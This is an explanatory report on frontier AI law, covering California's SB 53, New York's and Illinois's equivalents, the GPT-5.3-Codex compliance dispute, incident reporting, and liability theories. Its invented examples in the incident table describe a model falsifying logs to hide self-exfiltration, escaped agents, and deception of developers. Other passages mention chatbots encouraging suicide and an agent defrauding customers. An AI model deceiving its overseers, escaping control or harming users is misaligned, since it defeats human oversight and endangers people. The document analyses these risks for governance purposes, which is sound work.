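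The AI Office can judge developers' safety practices better than most outsiders because it can compare confidential answers from about ten companies. If eight of them monitored their agents during training, the Office could ask the rest why they did not. It would find it harder to enforce a method that only one company used, because explaining what the others lacked might reveal a trade secret.

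## US state laws that make published safety plans binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and lets the state fine a large developer that departs from its own published safety plan. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how a developer should assess and reduce risk, SB 53 leaves most of those choices to the developer. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53 in laws that start to apply on 1 January 2027.

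### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company has to:

1. Publish a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, when it adds safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally.
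2. Follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
3. Report on each new model by the day of release. The report gives the model's intended uses and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.
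5. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

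Companies can easily weaken some of these duties. A company that rarely assesses the risks of internal use has few summaries to send. The 30-day rule also seems to let a company relax its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change afterwards, although its report on the model might reveal the change.

Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model. However, the penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue that broke the law by concealing an incident would face no fine under SB 53.

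### Why the developer writes the plan

California first tried to regulate safety more directly. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group to recommend an alternative (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The group's report proposed the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

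Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend letting companies write the safety plans that the state enforces, because companies have much of the technical expertise and their disclosures can help governments write better rules later. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, since AI changes faster than lawmakers can revise detailed rules. A state official can ask whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing the best way to test for biological risks.

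But a company can also comply by promising little. Suppose company A promises ten safety tests and runs eight, while company B promises three and runs all three. Only A has broken the law, even though it tested its model more thoroughly. A's lawyers might advise it to promise eight tests or fewer next year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

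Publication gives companies some reason to write stronger frameworks, because customers and researchers can compare them and criticise weak ones. But outsiders are much less able to check whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

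### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as High, one level below Critical, in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required.

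OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards against people who misuse the model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors pass suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber abilities. The Midas Project was concerned instead with misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

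*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes two readings of the framework. The Midas Project thought that a High cyber rating was enough to require misalignment safeguards. According to OpenAI, a model with that rating needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

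The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did not, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one lacked long-range autonomy.

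Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have either followed its plan or changed it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Both had a stake in a strict reading, since Encode had sponsored the bill and the Midas Project had made the allegation. But OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous supports part of their complaint.

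A simple calculation shows how ambiguity helps the company. California could win by persuading a court to accept the stricter reading, which has a probability *r*. If that failed, it could still win by proving that the model had long-range autonomy, with a probability *a*. Its overall chance is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*.

If *r* is 50 percent and *a* is 20 percent, the state has a 60 percent chance of winning. If the framework had clearly required the safeguards for every High model, *r* would be close to 100 percent and the state would almost certainly win. A company therefore lowers its expected penalty by writing a vague framework. The good-faith exemption would not protect the company here, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. But a court might impose only a small fine for an honest misreading, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

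In contract law, when an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

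### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. The examples here are invented.

| Clause | Would count | Would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury | Criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies | Spies steal the weights, but nobody is hurt |
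| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An agent attacks a power grid without human oversight and does $2 billion of damage | The same attack does $900 million of damage and injures nobody |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | An escaped agent interferes with a factory robot, which injures a worker | An escaped agent deletes a company's files |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | During ordinary work, a model falsifies its logs to hide an attempt to copy itself to an outside server | A model falsifies its logs in a test designed to tempt it into doing so |

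The thresholds for a catastrophic risk are the same as in the Illinois Act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. An attack that cost $200 million to repair and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would be below the damage threshold.

The clause on deception is the only one that covers a dangerous event before it has hurt anyone, so it matters most for preventing disasters. It is also the most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face. But the developer has to judge whether the model deceived it or merely made an error, whether a test was designed to provoke the behaviour, and whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that would rather not report can find reason for doubt on each point.

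Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its definition of a reportable incident by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The bill's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes a theft of model weights that damages only property. An employee whose job covers such incidents could therefore be protected for reporting one that the company had no duty to report.

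The public will learn little about the incidents that companies do report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it describes.

### New York and Illinois

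New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much of California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks in New York and California as identical. The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
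| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Regularly |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main addition | Whistleblower protection | A statement of ownership every two years | Yearly outside audit, and whistleblower protection |
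| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

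According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's 72 hours begin when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes the deadline stricter than its length alone suggests. Suppose a company finds strong evidence on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and so had until 4 April.

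California and New York both made their penalties much smaller before finalizing their laws. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### How much the fines deter

In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. A year has 525,600 minutes, so this is about $133,000 a minute. OpenAI would earn the maximum California fine in

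$1,000,000 / $133,000 ≈ 7.5 minutes.

In the deterrence condition, *S* would be $1 million. Even if the state were certain to catch a company and fine it once, the company would adopt a $30 million safety measure only if it valued the measure at $29 million or more for other reasons.

SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but does not explain how to count violations. If a company broke 20 promises on each of four models, a court could count four violations, with a maximum fine of $4 million, or 80, with a maximum of $80 million. A 50 percent chance of paying $80 million would outweigh the cost of the $30 million measure, but the same chance of paying $4 million would not. The first court ruling on how to count violations could therefore change the law's deterrent effect more than a modest increase in the fine would.

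A court order could cost a company far more than any of these fines. If a company earned $70 billion a year and a tenth of that came from one model, an order delaying the model by four weeks would cost it about $540 million in sales. SB 53 provides only for fines, but California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and allows courts to order changes to them. The state could argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice.

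California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what remedies a state can seek under this broader law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It asked for only $2,500 per violation, but it also asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

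Damage to a company's reputation could also matter more than the fine. A judgment that a company ignored its own safety plan would give business customers a reason to doubt its other promises, and would be especially unwelcome to a company about to sell shares to the public. Like the fine, this deterrent works only if someone discovers and proves the breach.

### Who checks the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services should not need many people to read the reports. If ten developers each sent four summaries a year, it would receive 40. Checking their accuracy would take much more work and would require access to the companies' evidence. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports, but gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand the test results behind a summary.

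The office normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it has had to acquire AI expertise. At least one writer who worked with Singer and colleagues has since joined the office. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in 2025 that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block.

Bonta can also use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, but even a well-resourced state may not get the facts quickly this way. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. When he sued in November, his office complained that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about its security incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

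New York's arrangement may prove stronger. Its new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must fund the program's administration, so its budget depends less on the state's other priorities. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, for example after an incident, without a new statute. However, its own fines are small. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement faces $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid contributions.

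### Attempts to override the states

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning that federal law overrides them. In 2025, it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. California Attorney General Bonta and other opponents argued that states could respond flexibly to a fast-changing technology, and the ban failed that July, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, as his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes, and the final bill did not include preemption.

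President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Just over a week later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court or support a company that does.

Federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law, as it did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law that required AI developers to avoid discrimination by their systems. xAI sued, and the United States joined the case against Colorado. The state repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a milder one, according to Akerman. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

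In November 2026, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that some members of Congress were proposing independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. Like the whistleblower bill, this proposal will lapse unless Congress passes it before its newly elected members take office in January. The November elections also affect the state laws, because voters in California, New York and Illinois were choosing the attorneys general who decide whether to sue under them. California will also have a new governor, because Newsom could not run again.

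### One federal rule or several state laws

A federal law would apply in every state, including those with no frontier AI law. Federal agencies also have classified information about cyber and biological threats, which a state emergency office is unlikely to see. There is also a democratic argument for a federal law. SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, so legislators elected only by Californians can shape how a company in Texas tests its models.

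Companies complain most about having to comply with many different laws. The trade group CCIA has pointed out that New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The objection has some merit, but a company can usually satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. OpenAI supports setting a national standard this way and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. Compliance would become harder if New York's office added many requirements of its own, or if other states chose a different model.

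States can act while Congress is unable to agree, which was Newsom's argument when he signed SB 53. Several enforcers also make it harder for a company to escape. If each of three attorneys general had an independent 20 percent chance of discovering and proving a breach, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent.

The true figure would be lower, because all three would rely on much the same evidence. But if one attorney general was reluctant to take a large local employer to court, another could still sue.

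A federal law could set a minimum and let states keep stricter rules, such as Illinois's audit requirement, or set a maximum and override those rules, even if its own duties were weaker. If Congress preempted state laws without imposing any duties of its own, developers' safety plans would become voluntary again.

Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York's law has a similar provision. Congress could apply the same principle to the laws' other duties, so that companies followed one set of rules and states gave up theirs only for federal rules at least as strong.

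## Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The state safety laws cap their fines, but people injured by an AI system can sue those responsible under tort law for the full value of their losses. Judges developed most of tort law case by case, and in the United States it varies by state. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), tort law applies to risky activities in general, so AI developers are already liable for some harms without any new statute.

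The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, and the liability rule affects how careful it will be. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability, which covers harm from defective products, combines elements of both.

### The Hand formula

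In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard, and Judge Learned Hand had to consider whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that a careful owner takes a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a $50 million safety measure would eliminate a 1 percent chance that a model causes a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, so a developer that skips the measure is negligent. If the measure lowered the chance only to 0.4 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by $60 million and still be worth its cost. If it lowered the chance only to 0.6 percent, the reduction would be $40 million, and a careful developer could leave the measure out.

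Juries seldom do this arithmetic. In California, judges simply ask them how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

The formula gives developers the right incentive only if victims can win their cases. If victims won 30 percent of the time, a developer that skipped the $50 million measure would expect to pay $30 million in damages, so it would save money by being negligent.

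### What strict liability adds

If the developer takes the $50 million measure and a 0.4 percent chance of the accident remains, the average loss is still $40 million. Victims bear that loss under negligence, because the developer was careful, whereas the developer bears it under strict liability.

Now suppose the developer expects to earn $35 million from the model after paying for the measure. For another $10 million, it could develop a new safeguard that halves the remaining risk. Its expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

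| Choice | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the existing measure | 35 | 35 − 40 = −5 |
| Release with the new safeguard too | 35 − 10 = 25 | 35 − 10 − 20 = 5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an AI developer could make a model safer by inventing a new safeguard. Under negligence, it would release the model without the safeguard, since victims would struggle to prove that it was careless not to invent one. Under strict liability, it would develop the safeguard first, or not release the model if the safeguard proved impossible. Strict liability therefore gives a company reason to look for new precautions and to limit what it releases.

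### What an injured person has to prove

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer did | Failed to take reasonable care | Supplied a defective product commercially | Carried out the activity |
| What caused the injury | The lack of care | The defect | The danger that makes the activity abnormal |
| Does it cover a model used only internally? | Yes | No | Yes, if a court accepts that the activity qualifies |

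A negligence claim requires a duty of care. Developers owe one to strangers as well as customers, because everyone has a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring people or damaging their property. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The model cannot be sued for fraud because it is not a legal person, and under existing law the developer had no duty to prevent the customer's loss. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.

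The victim must then show that the developer was careless. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a breach of a safety statute or of common industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance helps the developer but usually does not guarantee that it will win. If most frontier developers monitored their agents during tests, a victim could cite that practice as evidence against a developer that did not.

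Causation is harder to prove when someone else misused the model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has to show that the criminal used that chatbot, that he could not have carried out the attack without it, and that the missing safeguard would have stopped him. The victim of a bank fraud might never learn that AI was involved.

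The misuse must also have been foreseeable. Developers' own public warnings make this easier to prove, but courts may still decide that holding developers liable would be unfair or bad for society. State courts have disagreed about when gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

Ramakrishnan thinks these obstacles are smaller than they look, because courts often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could conclude that the negligence had caused it.

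Product liability avoids some questions about the developer's conduct but raises others, including whether software is a product. American courts have not settled this. A California judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app was.

If an AI model counts as a product, the victim has to show that it was defective. A manufacturing defect affects an individual item, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A harmful tendency in a chatbot affects every copy, so it is more likely to count as a design defect. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks and benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expected, and under that test a victim may not need to show carelessness.

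### Suits over chatbots

The best-known suits against AI developers concern suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes how the judge also let through a consumer-fraud claim under Florida law, which alleged that chatbots had posed as real people or licensed professionals. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

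The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. They claim the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch its model a day before a Google announcement. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. It also alleged that Adam had been mentally ill before he used the chatbot, which would make causation harder to prove.

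Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California on a single day that month. In December 2025, a bank acting for a dead woman's estate also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions that led her son to kill her. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, the plaintiff is suing over deepfake images, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*. In mid-2026, Ramakrishnan said courts had only started to decide the first major batch of suits over such models.

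States besides California have also gone to court, often under consumer-protection laws. Utah sued Snap in 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

Some companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Both also faced bad publicity and a federal inquiry, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of damages contributed.

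Chatbot suits are a small part of AI litigation. *Visible to the Court* (2026) reviewed 559 US federal court opinions in cases where the parties' arguments involved AI. Judges relied mainly on existing legal doctrines and created few rules specific to AI. The researchers also found large gaps between the harms in these opinions and those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Whether a harm reached a decision depended more on whether existing statutes recognised it than on where AI had hurt people.

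Part of that gap may come from looking only at federal opinions. The Raine case and the seven suits that followed it are all in California's state courts, and many cases settle before a judge writes an opinion.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI prefer stricter rules, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because it is broad. A developer can be negligent in how it stores model weights, gives a tester access or uses a model internally, even if it never sells the model, and product liability would not cover these cases.

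His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, strict liability discouraged a release that would earn the developer $35 million and cause $40 million in harm on average. If users also gained $20 million more than they paid, the release would benefit society by a net $15 million, but the developer would still hold the model back unless it found a new safeguard.

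The same problem affects which questions a developer lets its model answer. Suppose a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. If the developer had to pay for every such death, it might make the chatbot refuse to discuss diagnoses, even if the chatbot's answers prevented more deaths than they caused. Supporters of strict liability suggest subsidising useful AI to make up for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer could take the money and still save on damages by blocking risky answers.

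He also doubts that lawmakers could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software would. Courts would have to weigh the risks of finding flaws against the benefits for people who defend computers, as they already do in negligence cases.

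Negligence has a weakness of its own, because victims may have to pay for experts and search through a company's records to prove carelessness. Many suitable experts have worked for the large AI developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine":

1. The victim shows that the model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide.
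2. That behaviour alone counts as enough evidence of carelessness for the case to go to a jury.
3. The developer can present evidence that it took reasonable care, and the jury decides.

A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Either version would extend an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, or "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it.

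Courts could treat a model's behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a crime or deliberate wrong when done by a person, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. The doctrine would help claimants most in these cases. A model that gave a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis has not clearly malfunctioned, so the patient's family would still need other evidence of carelessness.

### The case for strict liability

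In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts ask too few questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts likewise to examine how a developer tested a model, but not whether the developer should have released it at all.

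Weil gives the example of a developer that runs all the standard tests, but someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil considers this a serious gap because AI safety is unsolved, so following best practice may not be enough. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person who creates the danger pays for the harm however careful they were.

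Ramakrishnan disagrees, and argues that courts can find that releasing a product was itself negligent, as a Pennsylvania court recognised in 2014 for drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He also expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that says it could not have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour.

The drug example is only a partial answer to Weil, though. A frontier model may be very useful to millions of people and still carry a small risk of disaster that nobody knows how to remove. It would not be so harmful that nobody should use it, and a jury might well decide that releasing it was reasonable. The developer would then have no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk.

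Courts are unlikely to adopt Weil's rule on their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually do not apply strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. A legislature could do so by statute, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill. It would make developers strictly liable if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP caused any of the following:

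- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill would also void contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability. Victims of smaller accidents, such as one causing $900 million of property damage, would keep their existing claims but might still have to prove negligence.

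The high thresholds partly address Ramakrishnan's worry about useful models, since most mistakes do not kill 100 people. However, the bill would count total harm over any 12-month period as well as harm from a single event. If 300 million people a year asked a chatbot about their health, fatal mistakes affecting one in three million of them would cross the threshold. The developer might then have good reason to make the chatbot refuse medical questions.

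Anat Lior, a law professor, would use strict liability for now and move to negligence later. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she compares AI today to early cars, before manufacturers had seat belts and airbags. Once developers have effective safeguards, courts will find it easier to say what reasonable care requires.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author on the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, would rely more on contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he notes that software companies already use contracts to disclaim most liability, and that users have little power to object. He proposes that AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer negotiate terms for each use. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation for losses but accept much less of the risk for a hospital.

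In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish enough about their models for customers to judge the risks. Customers would know beforehand what they would receive if the model failed, and would not have to win a lawsuit to get it.

This works less well for people who have no contract with the developer, such as a pedestrian injured by a florist's AI delivery system. Ball would include provisions to compensate such people, but, as one reader objected, they cannot negotiate over those provisions. Ball also says his system probably would not cover catastrophic risks.

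### Why a developer might not look

Liability can discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. If a company's own study shows that its chatbot harms depressed users, victims can use the study to prove causation and to show that the company knew about the harm, which can lead to larger damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive not to test their products, but regulators can often require them to. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially worrying in AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

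Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. An investigation costs $2 million and would find the flaw, which the developer could then repair for $60 million. On average, investigating and repairing costs

2 + 0.2 × 60 = $14 million

and prevents $40 million of harm. If the developer does not investigate, it pays only when victims win. If their chance of winning is *w*, its expected damages are

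0.2 × 200 × *w* = 40*w* million dollars.

The developer therefore saves money by investigating only if *w* is above 35 percent.

Under negligence, victims who have little evidence might win only 25 percent of the time, which gives the developer a reason not to investigate its model's risks. A court could raise victims' chance of winning by treating the failure to investigate as negligent. The malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, would also raise that chance when a model behaved outrageously.

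Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. If this raised their chance of winning to 50 percent, the developer would investigate. But if their main difficulty was proving causation, their chance might stay at 25 percent. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of causation is then even more dangerous to the developer, because victims need little else to win. So a developer might prefer a form of release that leaves no record of who used its model. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold it liable for choosing a riskier form of release without good reason.

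Product liability works much like strict liability if a court looks only at what consumers expected. If the court weighs the risks and benefits of the design, the company's internal tests become important evidence, and the developer again has a reason not to run them. Under Ball's system, a developer that promised to cover a customer's losses would want to find flaws that could hurt that customer, but might still ignore dangers to other people.

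Legislatures could make developers that fail to investigate pay extra damages. In the example, if victims win 25 percent of the time, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of not investigating from $10 million to $20 million, more than the $14 million cost of investigating and repairing. Ramakrishnan suggests similar penalties for developers that do not hire independent evaluators.

But he doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

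### New liability laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud, while American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. Victims must show that a defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

The directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link was likely. The company can try to disprove each presumption.

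Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack by an AI agent. A company is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence weakens strict liability for dangers that nobody yet understands, which is where Weil thinks strict liability matters most.

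The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims suing under national negligence laws by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and other claimants that the Product Liability Directive does not cover still rely on national rules, which differ between member states.

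In the United States, a California law stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and lawmakers in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for minors. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

Other bills would create a safe harbour, which limits the liability of a developer that follows a stated standard. The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's abilities and limits, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Neither federal bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. California's SB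 813 offers much weaker protection, since a court only has to treat an approved audit as relevant evidence.

Ball considers a safe harbour a reasonable compromise if industry or a standards body writes good practices. A start-up with a better method could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more wary of letting regulatory compliance rule out liability, because regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

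A safe harbour can also remove the reason to exceed the standard. If it protected any developer that took the $50 million measure in the earlier example, no developer would gain financially from spending another $10 million on the new safeguard. The safe harbour could still increase use of the existing measure if lawmakers also made it easier to sue developers who skipped it. If victims of those developers won 60 percent of the time instead of 30, expected damages would rise from $30 million to $60 million, which is more than the measure's $50 million cost.

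## Harms too large to compensate, and insurance

Even under strict liability, a developer may have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit changes a company's behaviour.

### The judgment-proof problem

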